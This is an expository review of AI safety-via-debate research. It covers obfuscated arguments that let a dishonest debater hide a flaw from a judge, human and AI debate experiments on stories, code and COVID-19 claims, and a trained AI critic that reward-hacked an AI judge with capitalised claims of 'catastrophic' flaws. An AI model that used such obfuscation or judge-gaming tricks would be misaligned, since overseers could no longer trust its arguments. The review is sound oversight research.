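The false case is hard to attack because its sub-claim seems to have a 50% chance of being true. If the sub-claim were obviously false, the honest debater would attack it. If it were obviously true, the honest debater would attack the step from the sub-claim to the answer, because a true claim can't imply a false one. At 50%, the honest debater knows that either the sub-claim or the step is wrong, but not which.

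A version in formal logic shows how quickly the flaw becomes hard to find. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". An implication counts as true whenever its first part is false. So if A is false, only the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, only the second is wrong. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using new statements B and C, which makes four assertions. Exactly one is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions. The honest debater is certain that the argument fails, but must admit that any given assertion is 99.9% likely to be true.

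The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. That matters because the debaters are normally copies of the same model, and most of the other rules rely on each knowing what the other knows.

#### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two very large primes. Nobody has publicly identified the primes. But tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors, so it's easy to establish that RSA-2048 has factors other than 1 and itself.

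Suppose two debaters are arguing about whether the number RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test for whether a number has such factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The proof consists of two claims, that a lemma (a preliminary result) is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies numbers with such factors correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor smaller than X and none larger than X. They choose X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the error is equally likely to be in either claim.

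The honest debater can reply only that at least one of these claims must be wrong, since the proof shows that factors exist. Knowing which claim is wrong would reveal something about where the factors are, and a debater who could always tell could find them by repeating the question with different values of X. The dishonest debater can make almost the same reply. They say that their own argument shows there are no factors, so the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake, although they can't say where.

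The judge sees a detailed argument from each side, along with a claim that the other side's argument contains an unidentified mistake. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost any step in the dishonest argument if it has been expanded into enough small steps.

A general rule about who should win in this situation doesn't solve the problem. If judges accept any argument unless the opponent can identify a flaw, as the original rules told them to, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument. If they reject any long argument that the opponent says is flawed, a dishonest debater can defeat true arguments just by making that claim.

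Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that RSA-2048 probably wouldn't cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one, but failing to find a factor is only weak evidence that the number is prime. The physics arguments worried them more, because they saw no comparable way for the honest debater to explain the difference to the judge.

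### How much a judge learns by checking

If an argument has n steps and exactly one is wrong, a judge who checks k different steps at random will find the flaw with probability k/n. If there are 1,000 steps and the judge has time to check ten, the probability is 1%. To raise it to 90%, the judge would have to check 900 steps.

A judge who fails to find a flaw also learns very little. If she starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to have one flaw or none, then after checking ten steps and finding them all correct, she should still believe there is a 49.7% chance of a flaw. In the model of choice described earlier, ten checks hardly move d away from zero.

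In a structured debate, the honest debater is supposed to make random checking unnecessary. If they know where the flaw is, they can reach it among 1,024 steps by choosing the correct half ten times. If they have to guess each time, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, so the debate is no better than checking one step at random.

It is easier to find a flaw in an argument that has many. If 50 of an argument's 1,000 steps are wrong, ten random checks will find at least one of them about 40% of the time. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument that is short enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were wrong.

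The 2018 proof that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano think debate can only be trusted for problems in a class called MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out and check in full. That is a much smaller set than researchers had hoped for. When a proof that short exists, the debaters could write it down and have an AI system trained to imitate human judges check every step. A reader similarly suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments and then quote from each other's. Barnes agreed that this would work and thought real debates might look much like it, but it wouldn't help with arguments too long to write out.

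#### What the honest argument looks like

A judge might still choose correctly if honest arguments were short and clear, but some are long. Barnes and Christiano drew some of their physics arguments as trees, with each claim resting on the claims below it. Two of the honest trees had around 30 claims each when less than half complete. Another, about icebergs, had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached a point where the judge could decide. The honest debater would probably have lost if that debate had ended at one particular claim, because nobody had thought about which Wikipedia passages could support it.

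At the ends of the debate's branches, the debaters hardly disagreed. Their largest disagreement was over a claim that the honest debater considered about 100% likely and the dishonest debater considered 96% likely. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect of a person.

Small differences in how likely each step is to be right compound over a long argument. If an argument depends on 30 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being sound. If each is 96% likely, the chance is 29%. A judge who can't distinguish 99% from 96% therefore can't tell whether to believe the conclusion, even after reading every step carefully.

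### Whether such arguments give themselves away

The honest trees were also long and would fail if any one step were wrong. A judge who distrusted arguments for these reasons would reject many true answers, particularly on the hard questions for which debate is most useful.

Barnes and Christiano point out that honest experts often can't give their real reasons for believing a conclusion. This makes it harder to identify an obfuscated argument by the fact that it isn't the real reason anyone believes its conclusion. Experts use concepts and shortcuts that they trust from experience. To convince a layperson, they have to justify each shortcut or do without it, and the resulting argument may be long and unfamiliar even to them. On many questions, an expert can reasonably be 90% confident but couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check.

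The honest debater's best option may be to argue that the opponent should have found a flaw by now. If a true argument is simple enough that any mistake would be easy to find, the opponent's failure to find one is strong evidence that the argument is sound. This is why the RSA-2048 trick should fail. But this reply only works if the honest debater knows that mistakes in this sort of argument are easy to find, and can convince the judge of that. Even experts can be wrong about this, as when mathematicians have believed incorrect proofs for years.

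Even when the honest debater is right, the reason may be hard to convey. Barnes told Filan that having solved many mechanics problems might make her suspicious of an argument that worked through all the forces when an argument from energy would be simpler. A dishonest debater could say that in their experience the forces approach works better, and the judge would have to go through many past problems to find out who was right. Barnes said she would have no idea which ways of arguing were reasonable in a field like quantum physics.

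A reader proposed that the honest debater start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step but expected the same difficulty, because the judge would again have to evaluate an expert's sense that one approach was messier than another. She seems right about judges who know nothing about the field, but this is less clear for judges who know a little, since some general facts, like the difference between testing whether a number is prime and factoring it, can be explained in a sentence or two. Nobody has established how often an honest debater could find such a fact.

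### Evidence from AI debaters and planted flaws

Later papers tend to describe obfuscated arguments as an established problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier empirical work, citing the physics debates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it among the remaining problems and notes that an opponent facing such an argument can do no better than random guessing.

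The evidence from the physics debates is weaker than this suggests. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters could produce such arguments. They had written some, looked them over and concluded that someone could become good at it with practice. In reply to a reader's question, Barnes said the team had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the flaws. The logical construction is sound, but it remains uncertain how easily a debater can carry it out in ordinary language without an expert noticing. Barnes also thought that AI systems might be better at it than people.

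Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how the problem might arise in software development. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. In a debate that goes well, the reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the two narrow their disagreement until it depends on which version of a code library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the rest. But if the program fails in a way that neither system can easily identify, the reviewer has nothing specific to show the judge. They propose a protocol, prover-estimator debate, that lets the reviewer express doubt as probabilities instead of having to find the mistake.

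So far, trained AI debaters seem to have found cruder ways to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where the judge was also an AI system, the critic pointed out specific mistakes in solutions to mathematics problems, but it also wrote in capitals and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of its visible output, the critic learned to fool the judge and accuracy collapsed. The researchers worry that the limit might also prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors.

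These results don't show that obfuscated arguments are rare or hard for AI systems to construct. A debater that can win by writing in capital letters gets no extra reward for constructing a thousand-step argument. If better judges stopped falling for simple tricks, training might favour more elaborate ones.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained AI systems in a version of prover-estimator debate, using questions about long passages of text. The systems exploited weaknesses in their opponent or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. But the starting model had only about a billion parameters, very small by current standards, and probably couldn't have sustained a long, plausible false argument.

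Most debate experiments record only whether the verdict was right, so it is also hard to tell from them whether judges can find flaws. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that a judge might reject a false answer without noticing what was wrong with it. The judge may have been lucky, or may have used a rule of thumb that would fail on harder questions. They also note that if accuracy falls as questions get harder, judges might simply be making more random errors, or debaters on both sides might be relying more on bad arguments because telling the truth has become less of an advantage. The second would be worse for training, and experimenters can distinguish the two only if they know what the real flaws are.

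Recchia and colleagues assembled correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts identified the mistake in most of the flawed solutions. In some of the programming examples, an argument is right that a solution is wrong but mistaken about why, so a judge who looked only at the conclusion would miss the problem. The researchers tested AI models on these materials and, on the medical questions, compared them with a human clinician. They did not test lay judges in debates.

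Even a good result from lay judges would answer only part of the question. Experts had already found the flaws in these solutions, and the surgery answers, for example, are only about 11 sentences long, so a judge could check every sentence. An obfuscated argument may have a thousand steps, with nobody able to point to the flaw. But judges who often missed the mistake in 11 sentences would be very unlikely to find one in the longer argument.

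## Accuracy when debaters can read a source the judge cannot

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers ran four experiments in which people judged debates about short stories that the debaters had read in full and the judges had not. All four took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Stories suit these experiments because a careful reader can usually answer questions about them, but a judge who hasn't read them can rarely guess the answers from general knowledge. The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. The other two found a benefit, but in one of them only when the debaters were people rather than AI systems.

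### When judges could search the story

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported the earliest experiment, in which 14 freelance writers each wrote a single argument of up to 500 characters for an assigned answer and attached one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if the answer was false. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story in that time. They had only the story on some questions, the story and the quotations on others, and the story, quotations and arguments on the rest.

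The quotations improved workers' accuracy slightly, but the arguments did not. About half of the questions had a false answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers considered the best of the wrong options. On these questions, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with the quotations, and 72% with the quotations and arguments.

More time probably wouldn't have changed this, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Some workers distrusted the arguments, and 21 of the 91 who answered a survey said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them. But workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who didn't. Workers were also slightly more likely to choose longer arguments, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. False arguments were no longer than true ones, so this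 preference should have had little net effect on accuracy.

The two writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the other's flaws. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments to test whether this was the problem. They also used more careful judges. They hired 32 people, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and the payment scheme made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure.

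With only the story and quotations, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and they abstained on the rest. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. When the team changed the payments so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong verdicts was almost the same with arguments (13.3%) as without them (13.7%).

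### When judges saw only quotations

In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave judges no access to the story. They recruited 19 people as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted real quotations so that the judge knew they came from the story. After each round, the judge could ask questions and chose whether to continue. In consultancy, the single consultant had twice as much space, so the judge had about as much to read in each round as in debate.

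Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant (p = .04). Differences in practice or skill may have affected this result, because the team introduced consultancy about four months after debates began and the participants changed over time. The researchers partly controlled for these differences.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of the 87 AI debates and 80% of the 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at defending false answers. As a consultant, it fooled the judge 13% of the time when it did so, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants. When it defended a true answer, judges were right only 74% of the time. GPT-4 also used quotations badly, supplying less than half as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters did. In debates,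 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared.

The judges' scores suggest that even the human debates were only modestly useful. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions, where they would have done better to stop immediately. Logarithmic scoring penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the low scores partly reflect overconfidence.

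#### Debaters selected to be persuasive

Khan and colleagues tried AI debaters again in 2024, with a stronger model and a way of making it more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, then selected the one it rated most likely to convince a judge, without information about which answer was true. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. Consultants could write 300 words, which kept the two kinds of transcript about the same length.

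The researchers hired 30 judges and kept 21 based on how often they agreed with each other and how well they explained their verdicts, not on how often they were right. In the main test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Debate's advantage was significant both when judges read finished transcripts (p = .001) and when they could question the AI systems themselves (p = .048).

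The 88% accuracy is 28 points higher than the 60% that people scored without any help, but the 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, which may have been easier or harder. The high accuracy doesn't seem to be a fluke of one set of questions. In seven smaller experiments that the team ran while developing the method, judges of finished debates were right between 86% and 92% of the time. People who could read the whole story without a time limit scored 89% on a wider set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues expected readers to do better than that on the study's own selection of questions, so 88% is close to what a careful reader would score but probably still below it.

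More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Most of the evidence for this comes from AI judges, but people were also less accurate when they judged debates between two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants misled AI judges more often. Michael and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, although either change could be due to chance.

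### Why the results differ

The experiments compared debate with quite different things:

| Experiment | What the judge could read of the story | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | 73%, with story and quotations | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for five minutes | 75%, with story and quotations | 72% |
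| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 74%, with consultancy | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Quotations only | 80%, with consultancy | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Quotations only | 78%, with consultancy | 88% |

In the first two experiments, judges could find much of the evidence themselves, so the debaters had less to add. Reading the arguments may also have taken time away from reading the story. In the one-turn experiment, workers typically spent only 3 seconds longer on a question with arguments (57 seconds) than on one without them (54 seconds).

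Debate length is a less convincing explanation. Two turns of argument helped no more than one, and Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Length may matter more for human judges. None of those who answered Khan and colleagues' survey said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. A fixed length also prevents judges from stopping too early, as Michael and colleagues' judges sometimes did.

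#### Verified quotations

Quotations probably matter most. If a judge can't see the story or tell which quotations are real, a dishonest debater can invent a different story in which the false answer is true. The judge is then in much the same position as the judge of the coin flip. In Khan and colleagues' system, software checked every quotation against the text and marked the matches as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. This gave judges some facts that didn't depend on a debater's honesty. In the survey, 81% of judges said they relied mostly on quotations.

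Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was less accurate when it saw arguments without quotations, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, because the debaters' arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

That result makes the two early experiments less surprising. Parrish and colleagues also gave the quotations to judges in the comparison condition, so they tested only the effect of the arguments, and found none. Neither later experiment tested people who had only the quotations, so much of the gap between 60% and 88% could come from reading well-chosen passages of the story rather than from following the debate.

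Quotations alone can't explain why debate beat consultancy, because consultants used them too. Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted slightly more per round than their human debaters. The difference is that a consultant chooses all the evidence the judge sees. A dishonest consultant can quote only the passages that seem to support the false answer. If the judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the judge can't tell whether it doesn't exist or the consultant is hiding it. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the judge had failed to get the important evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

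Unquoted claims are also more informative when an opponent is present. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can give some credit to a claim that the other debater could have refuted but didn't. The threat of revealing a pixel works the same way in the game with the hidden photograph.

It's less clear that debaters need to answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used the same kind of story questions with an AI judge. It found that double consultancy, which leaves out rebuttal, closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage seemed to come from showing the judge evidence for both answers. The debaters were small models, though, and more skilled ones might make better use of rebuttal.

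A verified quotation proves only that certain words appear in the story. One of Parrish and colleagues' questions is about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The true answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the false answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same lines, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The dishonest writer argued that wanting captives unharmed was typical of bounty hunters. The honest side replied that the story never mentions any. No quotation can prove that absence, so a judge who couldn't read the story would have to infer it from the dishonest debater's failure to quote a mention of bounty hunters.

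#### Questions from the judge

Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions, but Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they questioned the debaters or read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Questioning may not have helped because a good opponent already asks most of what a judge would want to know.

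Questions may be more useful when the judge has misunderstood what the debate is about. In Irving and Askell's informal computer science debate, for example, the lay judge misread the question and chose the dishonest debater. The question was whether two classes of computational problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. Both classes involve computers that can make random choices. For a problem in BPP, the computer must be right more often than wrong by a comfortable margin, while for one in PP any margin is enough. The debaters could show a small piece of a definition from Wikipedia but not a page that answered the question.

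Irving and Askell worried that a lying debater would hesitate and give themselves away. So they had the debaters write almost the whole debate with little input from a layperson, then showed the transcript to several other lay judges. Even the layperson who had been present throughout got it wrong. In the second debate, they allowed questions from only one judge and again showed the transcript to others afterwards. The later judges could benefit from the first judge's questions without seeing how long anyone took to answer.

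This fixed the problem in that one debate, but letting judges ask questions doesn't always reveal a misunderstanding. Michael and colleagues' judges could ask anything, yet they had misread or misinterpreted the question in 17% of the debates they got wrong. An honest debater can correct such a mistake only if something the judge writes reveals it. This may be a reason to ask judges to explain their current thinking, even when they have no questions.

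### How even the debates were

None of these experiments measured whether judges found the two cases equally good, but the judges' error rates limit how often they could have been guessing. A guess is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so they could have been purely guessing in at most 24%, and only if they were right in all the others. For Michael and colleagues' human debates, the limit is 32%. In the model of the choice, 88% accuracy means the true side typically led by about 1.2 units of noise, which is far from an even debate.

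In about a third of Khan and colleagues' finished debates, judges gave their chosen answer less than a 75% chance of being right. Some of these debates may have been less close than they seemed, since the judges tended to be underconfident.

Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, so the two answers were unlikely to be equally well supported. They paired each correct answer with the most tempting wrong one, partly because AI debaters often conceded when they had to defend an obviously false answer. The experiments therefore mostly tested whether judges could recognise a real difference between two plausible cases, and provide little evidence about what judges do when there is no difference.

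Parrish and colleagues had raters score the arguments out of 10. Arguments for true answers averaged 7.5 and arguments for false answers 7.2. The raters were assessing whether the writer had made the best argument available, so the close scores do not show that the two sides were equally strong. The best available case for a false answer may still be weak. The raters also noticed that some questions had a plainly true answer, which put the dishonest writer at a serious disadvantage. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of the story, and there the two sides seemed more evenly matched. Both answers could be defended, although one was better or more complete.

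### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both reviewed their judges' mistakes and recorded what contributed to each. In both experiments, the most common problem in debates was that the honest debater failed to use good evidence. This happened in 46% of the wrong verdicts with human debaters and 67% of those with Khan et al.'s AI debaters. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the honest debater either never quoted it or repeated an earlier quotation instead. Honest debaters also failed to answer their opponents in 21% of the wrong verdicts with human debaters and 26% of those with AI debaters.

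Judges made avoidable mistakes too. In a quarter of Khan and colleagues' wrong debate verdicts, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from debates that the judge ended after a single round, and 8% from debates that the judge ended immediately after switching sides. In either case, the honest debater had no chance to respond to the reasoning that decided the verdict. The researchers suggest an easy change, which is to make judges wait at least one more round.

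In most of these wrong verdicts, then, at least one of the two cases was not well argued. This makes the researchers optimistic, since better debaters should choose better quotations. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the decisive sentence is easier to notice when you already know the answer. In 26% of Khan and colleagues' wrong debate verdicts, the true answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on a large inference beyond the text. Choosing quotations more skillfully would help less with those questions.

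Dishonest human debaters also seem to have been better at finding a judge's weaknesses. Khan and colleagues recorded judges relying on false intuitions in 5% of wrong debate verdicts, compared with 29% in Michael and colleagues' analysis. Each team classified the errors itself, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

### Debates about code

A judge who can't see a story may be as intelligent as the debaters and lack only the text. In 2024, a team at New York University tried to create a larger gap between judges and debaters by asking people with no programming experience to judge debates about code. Judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. They could see everything needed to answer but didn't know how to read the code. They could also search the web.

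The team ran two pilots with five judges, who had previously judged debates for Khan and colleagues. Each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies on four questions. In the first, which used easy programming problems and GPT-4-Turbo, the AI systems couldn't argue competently for false answers. One function counted sentences beginning with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world". The consultant defending the false answer 1 kept saying that the text met the condition in an abstract or metaphorical sense, and the judge recognized that this was wrong. Other dishonest debaters contradicted themselves or admitted that their answer was implausible. One judge worked through the calculation unaided.

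For the second pilot, the team chose harder problems and switched to Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the instructions suggested lying. The researchers removed those instructions and gave the dishonest side a falsified record of the program's steps to help it argue in more detail, but this made little difference. On the harder problems, the AI systems made many mistakes even when defending the true answer.

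The team abandoned the project in this form but didn't consider it evidence against debate. Judges did well in consultancy, which meant the dishonest consultants weren't good enough to create the problem debate is supposed to solve. The researchers thought models without the usual training against deception might work better. Judges could also search the web, but they visited fewer than one site per session on average. If judges elsewhere search as little, giving them a way to check facts won't help much unless the debaters tell them what to look for.

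### Later work without an information gap

Before Khan and colleagues settled on hiding the story from the judge, they tried to improve an AI judge's answers through debates in which the judge and debaters had the same information. This didn't work. When the judge already did well alone, the debate mostly added noise, and when it did badly, the debaters couldn't make good arguments either. The researchers spent only a few weeks on this and didn't train any debaters, so the result is weak evidence.

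Larger experiments with AI judges had similar results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes tests from 2024 on a wider range of tasks. When there was no information gap, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker AI judge directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews the same line of research and notes that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic than in debates about texts the judge could not read.

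These results may not carry over to people. A weak AI judge can be too poor at reasoning to follow a debate that a person would understand, while a person who can't see a story can still reason as well as usual. Future AI systems will probably differ from their judges in reasoning and persuasiveness as well as knowledge, and neither kind of experiment reproduces all three differences together.

More recent experiments have tested people on real-world questions. Carro and colleagues did not use a hidden source, and their judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = .028). In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging debates about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy. Both results are well below the 84% and 88% from the story experiments, but the questions were different, and many of these judges already believed one of the answers before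 the debate, whereas almost nobody has a prior opinion about an obscure science fiction story.

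## Accuracy when judges start with beliefs of their own

On real questions, a judge usually has an opinion or at least a hunch before the debate begins. In two recent experiments, researchers recorded people's answers beforehand and found that debate moved them towards the truth. A third group of researchers asked how much of people's apparent success in overseeing an AI system comes from what they already know.

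### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. The paper's final version covers claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the advantage was larger on COVID-19. The results below for each group of judges come from the COVID-19 claims.

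The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o, with sources to cite, debated over three rounds whether a claim was true. Judges could question them, and gave an answer before and after the debate. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Before the debates, the sceptics were right 62.0% of the time, only slightly less often than the mainstream judges, at 64.2%. A person's general outlook rarely determines whether they judge a specific claim correctly. Someone who correctly believes that masks work may still reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks protect less well than surgical ones. The experiment therefore tests whether a person's outlook makes debate less effective, more than whether debate can correct a false belief.

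Accuracy rose by about 7 points in each group, to 71.1% for mainstream judges and 69.0% for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups after accounting for each person having judged several claims (p = .66).

Debate helped both groups about equally, but in consultancy mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% while sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. This contrast between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .13). Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the second figure could be chance (p = .2).

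Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant too much. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They corrected a wrong answer in about 15% of sessions in both formats, so debate improved their accuracy only by making them less likely to abandon a right answer.

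Judges were less likely to correct a wrong answer when they were sure of it. After a debate, they corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence (below 40 out of 100), but only 33.3% of those they had held with high confidence (above 70).

### Little-known science

Carro and colleagues wanted judges who were more often mistaken, on subjects where few people have strong views. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes, and wrote ten specific questions about each. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The full study had 507 participants in five conditions, of which three tested judges on their own and two added a discussion after the debate.

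Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then answered a specific question on the same topic, in this example about US policy in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will find the false answer more plausible, but participants weren't always consistent, and their general and specific answers agreed in 67% of cases.

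The split between correct and false general beliefs was often close to even. Where it wasn't, a script randomly removed responses from the larger group. Balance matters because if every judge began with a false belief, even random changes of mind would look like progress, and the experiment couldn't show whether debates also lead people to abandon correct beliefs.

Each person then read only one debate or questioned only one consultant, so what they learned in one debate could not affect their judgment of another. The researchers told them not to look anything up. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant increase after correction for multiple comparisons. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that chance could easily explain.

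The table gives the results by starting belief for both experiments.

| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Little-known science, correct general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Little-known science, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

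Judges with a false general belief improved most, from 9 right answers out of 45 before the debate to 20 after it, but more than half of them were still wrong. The groups are small, and neither group's change was significant on its own.

These judges had a harder task than those in the story experiments because they had no verified quotations. In the supersonic debate, the honest debater said that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the United States had banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. The dishonest debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle this at once, but one who hasn't must decide which debater to believe without a way to check, like the judge of the coin flip.

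Some of the official answers may also be open to dispute. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them. A specialist might want to qualify one general statement they treated as true, that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs".

### How much of the gain came from the debate

With 92 judges, the final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67%. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing, so we can't conclude from this figure alone that the judges did better than chance. The evidence that debate helped is the rise from 41.3%, so it's important to know why the judges started so low.

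The debate group may have started low because of bad luck. If 92 people are mostly guessing, some groups will happen to guess badly, and they will probably do better if they guess again, even without help. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually low measurement to be followed by a more typical one. Judges' average accuracy before the debate or consultancy was 48.5% across the human experiments. If the debate group's low start was entirely bad luck, regression could account for about 7 of the 16 percentage points it gained.

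Guessing again probably can't account for the rest. If judges had guessed again, those who began with the right answer would have switched about as readily as those who began with the wrong one. Instead, 19 of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer switched (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer (11%).

Judges in the two discussion conditions provide a further check, because they also read a debate and answered on their own before the discussion began. They started close to 50%, which left less room for regression to the mean, and they gained less. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, and neither rise was significant. Across all three debate groups (324 judges), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the 16 points in the main comparison.

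That is also closer to the 7 points in the COVID-19 debates, where regression is less of a concern because judges started at almost the same level in debate and consultancy. Some judges there switched answers for reasons that had little to do with opposing arguments. In 90 consultancies, the consultant defended a wrong answer that the judge had already chosen, yet the judge changed to the right answer in 17 of them. The consultant's case may have been unconvincing, or some of the first answers may have been little more than guesses. Researchers therefore can't attribute every corrected answer to the debate.

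The evidence that debate beats consultancy is also weaker for the little-known topics than the separate results suggest. After the session, judges were right 57.6% of the time with debate and 48.75% with consultancy, a gap of about 9 points with a margin of error of roughly 15. The difference in accuracy gains is larger, at 19 points, but the consultancy group started 10 points higher, partly because 48 of its 80 members held the correct general belief.

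The experiments make it likely that debate can correct wrong beliefs, and that it does this more often than it overturns correct ones. They also suggest that the true side's advantage is small. In the model of the choice, 58.6% accuracy corresponds to a d of about 0.2, so a presentation cue favoring the false side by 0.3 would lower accuracy to about 47%. The true side had a larger advantage in the COVID-19 debates, where the same cue would lower accuracy from 70% to about 59%.

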